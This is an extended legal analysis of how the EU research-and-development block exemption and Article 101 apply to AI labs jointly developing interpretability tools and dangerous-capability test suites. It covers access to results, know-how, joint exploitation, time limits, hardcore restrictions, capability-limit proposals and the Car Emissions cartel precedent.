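The partners can only develop a test suite by running it on models, and Lab A may offer one that it has not released yet. If the contract defines the results as all data from the project, the access condition would require that B and C receive A's scores, with the right to exploit them. These two rivals would then have detailed information about A's next product. In its Guidelines, the European Commission lists exchanges of information about future product characteristics that matter to consumers among those it has treated as restrictions of competition by object.

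Defining the results carefully solves most of this. The agreement could define them as the test method, the software, the tasks and the pooled statistics that show whether the method works, and leave each lab's scores as its own data. The same definition would help if OpenAI and Anthropic turned the mutual testing they discussed in September into joint research, since neither would keep the other's data.

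The definition must leave the partners able to check the method. If A's scores are the only evidence for it, B and C need to see enough of them to judge the method. A better approach is to validate the suite on models that are already public, or to have E collect the scores and report only the combined figures.

In the interpretability project, a general finding about how models plan ahead is clearly a result. Whether a finding about one component of A's model is also a result depends on what the partners set out to do. If their research plan is to explain A's model, the explanation is the result, and all the partners must have access to it. A lab that does not want its rivals to have such an explanation should not offer its model as the subject.

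### Publishing the results

Open publication is the simplest way to give everyone access, and safety researchers often want to publish. It also makes exchanging information less risky, because information a company has made public for legitimate reasons is usually not commercially sensitive.

The contract must promise access to the results even if the partners publish them, and a paper gives its readers no licence to any patent on the method or copyright in the code. The partners should therefore release the software under an open licence that also covers patents, or license each other separately. Peer review can take months, so they also need private access from the day a result is final.

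Bain and colleagues describe the usual terms of contracts between universities and companies. Results are confidential by default, with an exception for scientific publishing, and the industrial partners may delay a paper while they apply for a patent. This delay does not affect access as long as the partners already have the results.

Dangerous findings are an obvious exception, because the partners cannot publish them.

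### Which existing assets count as know-how

Article 4 applies when the agreement does not include joint exploitation, for example when each lab uses the tracing software separately. The contract must then give each partner access to the others' pre-existing know-how if it is indispensable for exploiting the results. The owner may charge for this access, as with results, but the price must not block it. Bain and colleagues found that payment for existing know-how is common.

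The Regulation defines know-how as a package of practical information, gained from experience and testing, that is secret, substantial and identified. Information is secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible, and substantial if it is significant and useful for making the contract products or applying the contract technology. It is identified if it is described fully enough for others to check that it is secret and substantial. The definition predates any dispute about AI models, and some of a lab's main assets do not fit it well.

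| What a lab already holds | Is it know-how? | Would the other partners need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a private model | Arguable | Usually not, if each lab applies the method to its own models |
| Recorded activations | Doubtful for raw recordings | Rarely |
| Training recipe | Yes, if someone has written it down | Only if the method needs models trained in a particular way |
| Private test set | Very probably | Quite possibly, if new scores mean little without it |

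Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A private model's weights are secret and result from a great deal of testing. But know-how is normally knowledge of how to do something, and a lab could argue that the weights are the product itself. This will rarely matter, because B does not need A's weights to trace the computations of its own model. It would matter if the joint software relied on one of A's private models, for instance to write descriptions of the patterns it finds, because B and C could not then use the software without A's model. A could probably meet the condition by giving them paid API access to the model without handing over the weights.

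Activations are the values a model computes while it processes a text. Raw recordings of them look more like data than practical information, but a documented collection that researchers use to calibrate a tool comes closer to practical information. The other labs can usually record activations from their own models.

A training recipe, meaning the choice of data, settings and techniques, is know-how. Tricks that engineers have never written down are not "identified", but most labs write a good deal down. If the tracing method works only on models trained to be easy to read, B and C could not apply it without the relevant part of A's recipe, which A would have to share. A should check whether the method has this limitation before signing, because its recipe may be worth more than the project.

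Private test sets are the most likely to cause trouble. E's existing tasks and answer keys are secret and practical, and E developed them through testing. If the new suite's scores can be interpreted only by comparison with E's old ones, E would have to give B, which sells competing tools, access to its tests.

The partners therefore have to know what "indispensable" means, but the Regulation does not define it. The European Commission stresses in the Guidelines that partners need not share all their existing know-how. In a different context, when it assesses whether a cooperation needs a particular restriction, the Commission treats the restriction as necessary only if the cooperation would be impossible without it, not if it would merely be harder or less profitable. By analogy, know-how that only saves a partner time or money would not be indispensable.

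The promise can cover more than the research team expects, because a "party" includes its connected undertakings. If Google DeepMind joined the project, the promise would cover know-how held anywhere in the Google group. The promise probably does not cover know-how that a lab develops on its own after signing, which is neither pre-existing nor a result of the joint work. A partner could exploit this gap by having a private team solve the last difficult step, so the others may want the contract to cover such work too.

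### Designing the project so that little know-how is indispensable

The partners can reduce what they owe each other by choosing how they do the research.

They could develop the method on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The weights are not secret and so are not know-how, U can repeat every experiment, and the labs learn nothing about each other's private models. Each lab later adapts the method to its own models by itself. However, a method that works on an open model may fail on a larger private one, and a test suite for dangerous abilities is hard to calibrate if the open models fail every difficult task.

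Another way is to make the software self-contained, with all the code, settings and instructions that a user needs. If A contributes a trick from its own stock, A discloses it once, as part of the results, and nobody has to ask for more later. The partners can check this by having a researcher from U, who has never seen A's internal systems, install the package and reproduce the main result. The work takes engineers' time, and A has to decide early which tricks it is willing to share with its partners, or with everyone if they publish the package.

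For tests, a neutral body could hold the tasks, run them on each lab's model and report each lab's scores only to that lab. This protects E's private tests and stops labs from training their models on the tasks. But if the tasks are a result of the joint project, the right to submit a model for testing is not the full access that Article 3 requires, because the partners cannot study or improve tasks they never see. To avoid this problem, the partners could have the body write the secret tasks itself, outside the joint project, using a method and example tasks to which they all have full access. They would depend on the body's competence and have to pay for its work. If they appoint it together to apply the results for them, that is joint exploitation, and the next section's conditions apply instead of Article 4.

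The first two methods combine well for the interpretability project. The evaluation project probably needs the neutral body, because a test's validity depends partly on keeping its tasks secret.

### Borrowing clauses from Horizon Europe

Universities often base their drafts on the terms of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Those terms bind only projects it funds, but they are a convenient model, and U's lawyers will probably know them well. A consortium that copies them could still fail to meet the conditions in Articles 3 and 4 of the Regulation.

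The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, requires participants to give each other access to "background", meaning whatever they held before the project and need to carry it out or exploit its results. Background covers data, know-how and information in any form, including patents and other rights. Article 4 of the Regulation mentions only know-how, which must be secret, so it does not cover patents, which are public. If B held an old patent on tracing, Article 4 would not oblige B to license it, and the other labs could own software they were not free to use. The partners should follow the model grant agreement's wording on this point.

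The Horizon definition of results is less suitable because it covers any effect of the project, including data and information of every kind, and so would include A's scores on its unreleased model.

Horizon and the Regulation also separate research from exploitation differently. The European Commission's *Annex 5 Specific rules* (2022) includes using the results in further research outside the project in Horizon's definition of exploitation. The Regulation treats research and exploitation separately and allows limits only on exploitation. A clause that restricted "exploitation" in the Horizon sense could therefore restrict research by accident.

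Sample clauses can fall short of the full access to results that Article 3 requires. Law Insider's *Access Rights to Results*, a collection of contract wording, includes a clause that grants access only if a partner needs the results to exploit its own results. Another clause makes access free of charge for "internal non-commercial research activities", which a commercial lab could hardly rely on for most of its work. If the lab had to negotiate access separately for everything else, the clause would not meet the requirement.

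Horizon contracts usually grant access for other uses on "fair and reasonable conditions". Under the definition reproduced by EIT (2022), an EU innovation body, these can include financial terms or free access. A fair price will normally meet the Regulation's test too, but a small partner may be unable to afford it, so the contract should add that fees must not effectively prevent access.

Many consortia also list their background in an annex. This helps them show that know-how is "identified", but a closed list is risky because the partners may later discover that other know-how is indispensable. Adding a sentence that promises access to any other indispensable know-how would solve this.

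Bain and colleagues report that partners using a common university template often license their background only for the duration of the research and must return all of it at the end. Many contracts then allow access for exploitation on reasonable terms. Without such access, the template would break Article 4 if any of the returned know-how were indispensable.

### Exchanging sensitive information during the research

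Articles 3 and 4 concern what the partners receive so that they can use the results. The partners' researchers also talk to each other every week during the project, and some of what they know is commercially sensitive.

An exchange of information falls outside the ban if the research agreement does too and the exchange is objectively necessary and proportionate. The European Commission does not state in the Guidelines how it treats exchanges under an agreement that restricts competition but is covered by the block exemption. The Regulation disapplies the ban for such an agreement, so it should also cover exchanges that the research needs. The Regulation requires partners to share results and know-how, and penalising them for doing so would make little sense.

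"Necessary" has a strict meaning here, as it does for restrictions. If the joint team cannot study A's model without knowing its internal structure, A may disclose that structure to the team. But if the team could answer the same question with an open-weight model, an authority might object that the information was only convenient. The partners should note in the research plan why they need a private model, for example because the behaviour they are studying does not appear in smaller ones.

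Under the European Commission's Guidelines, non-sensitive information includes non-confidential technical issues that concern a whole industry, such as standards and safety matters, and non-strategic scientific data that benefits consumers. A general observation that models behave differently when they notice they are being tested would probably qualify, but A's plan to release a model in March, or to train one with twice the computing power, would not.

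Information also becomes less sensitive with age. In past cases, the Commission treated company data more than a year old as historical. In AI, a rival can probably learn little from a year-old test score, but a design choice from last year may still be in every model the lab sells.

The partners can reduce the remaining risk by limiting who receives the information. Each company can restrict it to a "clean team", a small internal group that takes no part in commercial operations and works under strict confidentiality rules. Safety researchers who also help prepare models for release would not qualify, so a lab may have to assign other people or temporarily change the researchers' duties. The partners can also have an independent trustee collect the labs' data and pass on only combined figures.

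One-way disclosure can be enough for an infringement. If an engineer from A mentions the March release in a project meeting, the law presumes that B and C will take it into account in their own plans unless they publicly distance themselves from it or report it to the authorities. Researchers from B and C should object at once, ask for the objection to be minuted, and leave if the discussion continues. Few researchers would do this without training, so the labs should train them before the first meeting.

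## Using the results jointly, and how long the exemption lasts

If the labs use the results separately, Article 4 requires their contract to give each lab access to any of the others' existing know-how that is indispensable for that use. This requirement does not apply if they use the results jointly, but Article 5 then sets other conditions, and the exemption for joint use eventually expires.

### What counts as joint use

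Exploitation includes using the results in-house as well as selling or licensing them, so partners can exploit the results jointly without selling anything.

According to the European Commission's Guidelines, partners can exploit results jointly in three ways:

- A joint team, organisation or company does the work.
- The partners together appoint a third party to do it.
- The partners divide tasks such as production and distribution, or restrict each other's use of the results, for example by territory, customer or field. One partner may even do everything under an exclusive licence from the others.

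Labs can use results jointly without realising it. A and B may think they use the tracing method separately because each applies it with its own engineers, but if they have promised to keep to different fields, their use is joint.

The partners can also agree on joint use after the research, provided the later agreement is between the same parties and the research agreement itself met the Regulation's conditions. The market share limit is applied to their share at the date of the research agreement. Suppose B and C sign a research agreement in December 2026 with 23% of the market for AI models, and decide in 2029 to license the results together. They can rely on the 23% even if they have 40% by then. If A joins them for the licensing, the exemption does not cover the new agreement because the parties are no longer the same.

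B and C's 2026 contract also needed the know-how clause, because the contract did not provide for joint use. If they left the clause out because they assumed they would probably license the results together one day, the 2029 agreement cannot fix the omission.

### Which results the partners may exploit together

Article 5(1) limits joint exploitation to results that are indispensable for producing the contract products or applying the contract technology. The results must also be protected by intellectual property rights or constitute know-how.

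The first condition stops partners from using a research project to justify selling other products together. Suppose the evaluation partners set up a company to sell their new test suite, and B and E also give it their older testing tools. The older tools do not depend on the joint research, so selling them through the company is ordinary joint selling by two competitors, which the Regulation does not exempt. A report based partly on E's old tests and partly on the new suite is harder to classify. The partners would be safer selling the new suite separately.

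The condition on protection is awkward for safety researchers, who often publish. Know-how has to be secret, so a method stops being know-how once a paper fully describes it. A patent could protect the method, but in Europe the partners would generally have to apply before publishing. Copyright in the software survives publication, but it protects the code and not the method behind it.

| Result | Can the exemption cover joint use? |
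|---|---|
| Published tracing method, no patent | No |
| Published tracing method, patented | Yes |
| Software that implements it, released under an open licence | Probably, because the partners keep the copyright |
| Secret test tasks written with a published method | Yes, for the tasks |

For a published method without a patent, the answer "no" often makes no difference to the partners, because anyone can use the method and a joint team that helps people to do so hardly restricts competition. It does matter if the partners want to restrict their own use. If labs A, B and C divided the fields in which each may use the method, the Regulation would not exempt the division, and outsiders could still use the method in any field.

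The partners must meet these conditions for as long as they exploit the results, so a leak could put the exemption at risk. If somebody posted the secret test tasks online in the third year, the tasks would probably stop being know-how. Under Article 2(2) of the block exemption for technology licences, the exemption lasts for the rest of the agreement if the licensee makes the know-how public. The research Regulation has no equivalent rule. The evaluation partners should therefore also own the copyright in the tasks and the software, so that the joint use does not depend on secrecy alone.

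### Each lab uses the method on its own models

In the simplest plan for the interpretability project, each lab applies the tracing method without restrictions from the others. Because the labs use the method separately, Article 4 applies and Article 5 does not.

If the labs don't exploit the results jointly, the exemption lasts only as long as the research, although they may use the method for many years. In its Guidelines, the European Commission accepts that research agreements without joint exploitation rarely restrict competition, and are likely to do so only if they restrict competition in innovation. Once the research has ended and each lab is free to do what it likes with the results, little remains that needs an exemption.

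Promises that continue after the research are the exception. The labs may want to keep sharing every improvement they make to the method, which might well be good for safety, but a lab that must give each improvement to its rivals has less reason to make one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026), on technology licensing, describe a similar case in which competitors license competing technologies to each other and must also share future improvements. This restricts competition in innovation if it prevents either of them from gaining a technological lead. The labs could publish their improvements voluntarily, or agree to share them for a limited time as part of a new research project.

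Labs that keep the method entirely to themselves risk losing the exemption. The Commission can withdraw it if the partners do not exploit the results in dealings with outsiders, for example by refusing to license them, and have no objectively valid reason. Danger would be a plausible reason to withhold tasks about pathogens, but a weaker one to withhold a general tracing method.

### A joint body licenses the test suite

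In the evaluation project, A, B, C and E could set up a joint company that owns the test suite and licenses it to other AI developers and testing firms. This would be joint exploitation by a joint organisation. The exemption also covers the partners' licences to the company, within the limits on intellectual property clauses described earlier.

E no longer has a duty under Article 4 to give B access to its old private tests. But if the suite's scores can be interpreted only alongside those tests, the joint company will still need access to them, and the partners should agree on this before they set up the company.

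The Regulation does not cover the company's licences to outsiders, and the parties still risk running a technology pool when they license through a company. The European Commission notes that a production joint venture may be operating a pool when it licenses its parents' combined technologies to third parties.

The joint company could also run the tests itself and sell the service, but licensing carries less risk to competition. The European Commission considers it unlikely that partners will shut out other companies if they exploit the results jointly only by licensing them to third parties. Joint production or distribution is more likely to raise prices or reduce output, especially if a partner has market power.

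### Firm E alone sells a testing service

The labs might prefer to leave sales to E, whose business is testing. A, B and C would give E an exclusive licence, and E would run the tests for customers. The partners would still be exploiting the results jointly, because they would be dividing the tasks.

Under Article 5(2), partners that take on production must be required to fulfil the other partners' orders for the product. "Product" includes services, so the duty can apply to testing. It protects partners that have given up production from being cut off from something they helped to develop. It does not apply in two cases:

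1. The agreement provides for joint distribution, by a joint team, organisation or company or by a third party that the partners appoint together.
2. The partners have agreed that only the partner that produces may distribute.

If E ran the tests and both B and E sold them to customers, E would have to fulfil B's orders. If only E sold them, the second exception would apply and E would have no obligations to the others under Article 5.

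That would disadvantage the labs. A might need its next model tested in March and find that E had no capacity until June. The right of access to the results might not help, because partners that divide tasks may limit access for exploitation to match that division, and a routine pre-release test probably counts as exploitation. The labs should therefore keep the right to run the suite on their own models and give E the exclusive right only to sell the service to others. If they also want to order tests from E, the contract should set a deadline and a way of calculating the fee, since neither is in Article 5(2).

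### Choosing between joint and separate use

| | Separate use | Joint use |
|---|---|---|
| Existing know-how | The contract must promise whatever is indispensable | No duty |
| Results | Any result | Only indispensable results that are protected or secret |
| Supply between partners | No duty | A duty if some partners produce for others, with two exceptions |
| Exemption after the research | None, but the partners rarely need one | Seven years from the first sale in the EU, then dependent on market share |

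Separate use suits the interpretability project, because a lab will want its own engineers to apply the method to its private models. The evaluation project is suited to joint use, because one body can keep the tasks secret and give every developer comparable scores.

Many projects will combine separate and joint use of the results. The interpretability partners might each use the tracing software on their own models and also license it together to outsiders. Article 4 applies only if the agreement "does not include joint exploitation", so on a literal reading any joint licensing removes the duty to share know-how, even for the separate uses. A lab might be tempted to add a small joint licensing scheme to avoid sharing a valuable training recipe.

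The literal reading is risky because the European Commission, in recital 13, ties the duty to each partner's need to exploit the results. A lab that cannot run the software without A's recipe has that need whether or not the partners also license the software together. It is safer to include the know-how clause for whatever the partners will do separately.

Joint use would also make an individual assessment harder to pass if the exemption does not apply for some other reason, because the Guidelines treat joint use as more likely to restrict competition than separate use.

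### Seven years from the first sale

If the partners exploit the results jointly, the exemption continues until seven years after the product or technology is first put on the EU's internal market. They qualify if they met the market share limit when they signed, or if no limit applied because they were not competitors. The exemption then holds for the seven years however much their market shares grow. The European Commission explains in recital 18 that market shares need time to settle, especially for an entirely new product, and that the partners need a minimum period to earn a return on their investment.

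A free release in the EU might start the seven years, though a launch in the United States does not. The Regulation does not define putting a product "on the market", but the EU's AI Act treats supplying a model free of charge in the course of business as making it available on the market, and an authority could take the same approach here. The partners would be prudent to count from the first day that customers in the EU could use the suite, even if it was free.

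Article 6 may also leave a gap. If the research ends in December and the joint company opens in June, it is not obvious what exempts the agreement in between. The text provides that the exemption "continues", which suggests that the Commission did not intend a gap. The partners can avoid the question by including the final pre-launch checks in the research.

If a project leads to several products, the seven-year period runs separately for each product in a separate market. A suite for testing hacking skills and a suite for testing knowledge of pathogens might well be in separate markets, since a customer that needs one cannot use the other instead. A second version of the hacking suite would normally be in the same market as the first, so it would not start a new period.

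The seven-year period is harder to apply if labs divide fields of use for a method they never sell. As explained earlier, a model that a lab trained with the method is arguably a contract product. If so, the period would start when the first such model went on sale in the EU. After it ended, the relevant market would be AI models, where A, B and C together have 53%.

### After the seven years

When the seven years end, the partners have to work out which market their product now belongs to and whether their combined share of it exceeds 25%. At signing, they assessed the market for existing products that the research might improve or replace. If the research produced something different, the relevant market may be different too.

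The limit now applies even to partners that were exempt from it at the start. Suppose the interpretability partners create a tool that meets an entirely new demand and license it together. They had no market share limit when they signed because no such product existed. If they were still the only suppliers seven years later, they would have 100% of the market and the exemption would end at once. For paid-for research, the partners must again add the shares of the other companies that the financing party pays to work on the same product.

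If the partners' combined market share is 25% or less when the seven years end, the exemption continues for as long as the share stays within that limit. If the share later rises above 25%, the partners keep the exemption for two more calendar years after the year in which they first exceeded the limit. Taylor Wessing also describes this extra time as applying only if the share is within the limit at the end of the seven years and exceeds it afterwards. For example, partners with 24% when the seven years end and 26% the next year get the two extra years, but partners already at 26% when the seven years end get no extra time.

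### A worked timeline

Suppose the evaluation partners set up a joint company to sell tests run with their new suite, and the results improve testing tools rather than AI models. The later market shares are invented, like the others.

| Date | What happens | Position under the Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The partners sign, with 18% of the market for testing tools | Exempt for the research period |
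| 1 September 2027 | The joint company starts selling in the EU | The seven years begin |
| September 2034 | The seven years end. B has 5%, E has 9% and the joint company has 8%, so the total is 22% | Still exempt, because the total is within 25% |
| 2035 | The joint company's share has grown to 14%, so the total is 28% | Above 25%, so the two extra years would be 2036 and 2037 |
| 30 June 2035 | The Regulation expires | No exemption after this date, unless new rules provide one |

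The joint company's whole market share counts because all the companies that control it are partners. In this example, the partners exceed the limit only because their joint product sells well.

Market shares are normally calculated from the previous calendar year's sales, so the 22% is based on 2033 and the 28% on 2034. Somebody could argue that the partners exceeded the limit in 2034, when they made the sales, and that the extra years are 2035 and 2036. The Regulation does not settle the point, but it expires before the end of 2035, so the answer makes no difference here.

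New projects may not get the full seven years, because the Regulation will expire before the period ends for anything first sold after 30 June 2028. Partners that sign in December 2026 have about a year and a half to get a product on sale in the EU if they want the whole period. If they need three years, they will have about five and a half years of exempt joint sales. The two extra years are even less useful to new projects, because partners can use both in full before the Regulation expires only if they exceed the limit by 2032, which means they must have started selling by 2025.

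The Commission may well replace the Regulation, perhaps with a transition like the one in 2023, but nothing obliges it to. Without a successor, the partners would have to assess the joint sales individually. Under the Commission's Guidelines, this assessment must take account of what the partners invested and how long they need to earn it back. If the investment led to an invention with exclusive rights, that period will generally not outlast the rights. The partners should therefore keep records of what the suite cost and what it has earned.

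They could also write an exit into the contract. In 2034, they would review their shares and the law. If the joint sales were no longer safe, the joint company would close and each partner could use and sell the suite by itself. The partners would need to agree in advance on who keeps the secret tasks up to date.

### Research with no clear end

Safety research is seldom finished, because new models will make a test suite too easy within a year or two, and a tracing method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. The Regulation exempts joint research for as long as it lasts, with no maximum, and does not define when research is complete.

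A programme without an end date could therefore, in theory, stay exempt until 2035 based on one market share calculation at signing. This would suit fast-growing labs. If B and C instead signed a new agreement for each project, they could pass with a 23% market share in 2026 and fail in 2028. But an open-ended programme could be too vague to count as a research agreement, like the renewable energy framework. The contract can be long if it is specific. For example, it could commit the partners to test one tracing method on each of the next four generations of open-weight models, with a list of experiments for each.

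Article 6 is also unclear about partners who continue their research while already selling an early version. Suppose the joint company has sold the hacking suite since 2027 and the partners are still writing new tasks in 2034. The seven years for the suite have ended and the partners have 28% of the market. The continuing research might keep the whole agreement exempt, or only the research part. Probably only the research part stays exempt. The Commission adopted the limit that applies after the seven years to protect competition while partners exploit their results together, and under the broader reading partners could easily avoid that limit by never declaring the research finished.

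The partners can protect the research by putting joint sales into a separate agreement between themselves, so that losing the exemption for one agreement need not affect the other. The research agreement would then need the know-how clause.

The contract should also settle how to classify later work on the suite. Writing tasks for abilities the suite does not yet cover is research, and fixing software faults is exploitation. Replacing tasks that have become too easy could be either, depending on whether the team has to work out how to measure something new. The contract could end the research when the suite has given consistent scores on two successive generations of models or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first.

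## Clauses that cost the project its exemption

A research contract can meet the conditions on market shares, access and joint use and still lose the exemption because of one clause. Article 8 of the Regulation lists *hardcore restrictions*, which the European Commission considers so harmful that any one of them removes the exemption from the whole agreement. Article 9 lists *excluded restrictions*. If one of these can be separated from the rest of the contract, only that restriction loses the exemption.

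Safety researchers are unlikely to propose a price cartel, but several promises they might want from each other come close to these lists.

| Clause | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| No separate work on the topic during the project | None, if the ban keeps to the project's field and ends with the research |
| No use of the findings for capabilities research afterwards | Very probably removes it |
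| No release of a model until it passes the joint tests | Very probably removes it |
| A common limit on capability | Very probably removes it, and without joint research there is no exemption to lose |
| No sales to certain countries or customers | Usually removes it |
| One fee for the test suite | Depends on who sells the suite |
| No licences for open-weight developers | Unclear |

Article 8 also covers agreements that indirectly have a listed restriction as their object, whether a clause does this alone or together with other factors the partners control. The 2010 regulation, whose list Freie Universität Berlin reproduces, introduced that list with the same words. A contract that made a lab repay its share of the joint budget if it later set up its own interpretability team would restrict independent research without banning it.

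A side letter can also cost the project its exemption. Putting a release promise in its own document, as an earlier section suggested, therefore protects the research contract only if the two are independent, meaning that a lab can sign one without the other.

### Bans on separate research

Article 8(a) protects the partners' freedom to do research, alone or with outsiders. A contract may never restrict this freedom in fields unconnected with the project. Once the joint research has ended, the contract may not restrict it in the project's own field or connected fields either.

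The interpretability partners can keep the exemption even if they agree not to do separate research in the same or a connected field while the project is running. Bristows' *The Research and Development Block Exemption (RDBE)*, a note on an earlier version of the rules, also lists a non-compete obligation in the research as exempt.

The ban must be limited to the field of the joint research or a connected field. "No other safety research" would be too broad for the interpretability project, because it would also cover research on protecting data centres against theft, which has little to do with tracing a model's computations. It is less clear whether evaluation science is a connected field, since the Regulation does not define "connected". A safer clause would read, "Until the joint research ends, the parties will not develop other methods for tracing the internal computations of language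 models, alone or with others."

Article 8(a) is also unclear about partners that leave early. It refers to the completion of the joint research, so on a literal reading a ban could bind Lab C for years after it left. The cautious solution is to release a partner from the ban on the day it leaves.

The labs may not want this ban even though it is lawful, because it leaves nobody working on another method if the joint one fails. They could instead require each lab to assign, say, ten researchers to the project and let the lab decide what its other researchers do. This would prevent a lab from joining in name only.

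### Keeping the findings out of capabilities research

A project loses its exemption if its contract bars the parties from using the findings for capabilities research after the project ends. It doesn't matter whether capabilities research counts as connected with the project's field, because the exemption does not allow restrictions on connected research once the project ends, or on unconnected research at any time.

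The labs could reasonably argue that each remains free to do capabilities research as long as it leaves out the joint findings. But Article 8 also covers indirect restrictions, and a researcher who has spent three years on the tracing method cannot forget it when moving to another team. To be sure of complying, a lab would have to keep its interpretability staff away from capabilities work. The clause would also break the separate rule that every partner must have access to the results for further research.

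No rewording of the clause achieves quite the same thing. The section on access describes two partial substitutes, a limit on named commercial fields and a policy that each lab adopts on its own. The partners can also choose research questions whose answers are unlikely to help anyone build stronger models.

### Limits on output and sales

Article 8(b) prohibits limits on output or sales, with four exceptions:

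1. The partners may set production targets if they produce the contract products jointly.
2. They may set sales targets if they distribute the products or license the technology jointly, through a joint body or an outsider they appoint together.
3. They may divide the exploitation of the results between them, for example by field of use.
4. While they exploit the results jointly, they may agree not to make, sell or license anything that competes with the contract products or technologies.

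The fourth exception would let B and E promise not to sell their older testing tools in competition with the new suite while the joint company sells it. If the promise continued after the joint sales ended, it would be a hardcore restriction.

A promise not to release a model until it passes the joint tests limits sales, since a lab cannot sell a model that fails. None of the exceptions applies, because the labs do not produce or distribute their models jointly, and the models do not compete with the test suite.

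The labs could argue that Article 8(b) concerns only the products of the research, and that a model is not one of them merely because it is tested. Recital 19 allows this reading. The article's wording is less helpful, because it refers to "output or sales" without specifying of what, while the items on prices and on active and passive sales expressly mention contract products or technologies. Even if the argument succeeded, the labs would have to explain why research on test methods needs a rule about when they may sell other products. Under the same recital, the exemption should not apply to agreements with restrictions that are not needed to achieve the benefits of the research.

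If A, B and C all sat on the panel that decides whether a model has passed, each could hold up a rival's launch.

A lawful version would separate testing from the decision to release: "Each party will run the suite on every new model before releasing it. Each party alone decides whether and when to release." A lab could then announce the score above which it would hold a model back. Such announcements are weaker than a joint promise, because one lab might release a model with a score that the other would consider too dangerous, and either could later change its mind.

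The duty to test would overlap with the EU's AI Act. Huijts, a competition lawyer, notes that the Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk but generally doesn't cover internal research models. A law requiring models to pass a particular test before release would solve the labs' problem, because the ban on restrictive agreements does not apply to conduct that legislation requires.

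Clauses on pausing raise the same issue. The partners may stop their joint research whenever they like, for example if it starts to produce dangerous findings. But an agreement that each lab will also pause training its own models would limit each lab's own research and output. A lab can pause without such an agreement, as OpenAI did when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026.

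### A common limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

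If labs only promise to hold back, their agreement is not a research agreement, because it involves no joint research. The Regulation, including its list of hardcore restrictions, would therefore not apply, and the labs would have to assess the agreement directly under Article 101.

Adding the limit to a research contract would not help, and the research would probably lose its exemption. Training a more capable model is itself research, so the limit would restrict each lab's freedom to do research as well as its output. The labs might agree to keep the limit only until the joint research ended, and argue that Article 8(a) allows restrictions in a connected field during the project. But the more they stressed the connection between their project and building models, the easier it would be to argue that the results improve AI models, a market in which A, B and C have a 53% share. Smaller labs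 could avoid that problem, but Article 8(b) would still apply to them.

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals, and that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause. An agreement can remove that disadvantage only by reducing competition over capability, which makes the common limits OpenAI wants a competition problem. Reducing competition may be justified if the danger is as great as many researchers believe, but the Regulation does not provide for this trade-off.

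Part of the proposal could become a research project. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, and OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations. The labs could jointly develop and publish better measures of capability and tests of whether monitoring works, while each lab sets its own limits. A lab could also announce its own limit, but if the announcement took effect only once its rivals had made the same promise, it would look much more like an agreement.

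The proposal followed a 12 September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace" the most advanced AI. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US law may treat coordinated pacing as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that the existing US statute for research ventures only partly protects it. Amodei's first step, giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a lab, is less of a problem because each lab can do it alone.

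The Commission has given Amodei's proposal little encouragement. Its technology spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, responded that companies have to prove their services are safe, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. Regnier was not aware of any contact from Anthropic about the proposal and said the Commission would not hold such bilateral talks anyway. Huijts is somewhat more hopeful about common safety standards, and thinks carefully structured discussions may be possible if they do not stop other companies from entering the market or growing.

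### The Car Emissions case

The European Commission has already punished companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. The German carmakers Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met often to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. According to *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the Commission's competition department, from June 2009 to October 2014 they coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged information about average AdBlue consumption.

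Cleaning more exhaust takes more AdBlue, so once the carmakers had agreed on tank sizes and ranges, each knew roughly how much cleaning to expect from the others. DieselNet quotes the Commission as saying that they "removed the uncertainty" about whether anyone would clean beyond the legal requirements. They had the technology to do better, and the law firm Ashurst summarises the infringement as an agreement not to compete on using its full potential to clean beyond the legal minimum.

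The Commission fined the carmakers a total of €875,189,000, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition*. Volkswagen's group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had to pay €502 million and BMW €373 million, as OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* reports. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case* reports that the Commission reduced all the carmakers' fines by 20%. The decision was the first in an EU cartel case to be based only on a restriction of technical development, without price-fixing or division of markets.

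The carmakers had also cooperated in ways the Commission's competition department did not object to. In the same letter, it lists eight forms of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter is not a Commission decision, but its reasons are useful to labs because they concern rivals' engineers working together on a product that harms outsiders. Five of them have close parallels in safety research:

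| What the carmakers did | Why the department accepted it | Parallel for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company added its own data for each car | Joint tracing software that each lab adapts to its own models |
| Focused joint development on one type of cleaning system | Each remained free to develop and sell others | Joint work on one tracing method, with separate work allowed |
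| Wrote common specifications for parts | These were minimum requirements, and each company could go further | A minimum set of safety tests |
| Discussed a refill network | They shared demand data only in anonymised and combined form | Pooled figures from safety tests |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation | A joint paper on AI regulation |

The remaining three were a standard filler neck, quality standards for AdBlue and warnings to refill the tank. The department doubted that customers would choose a car because of its refill warning, so coordinating the warnings barely reduced competition between the companies. A common format for reporting AI safety test results would probably also have little effect on competition.

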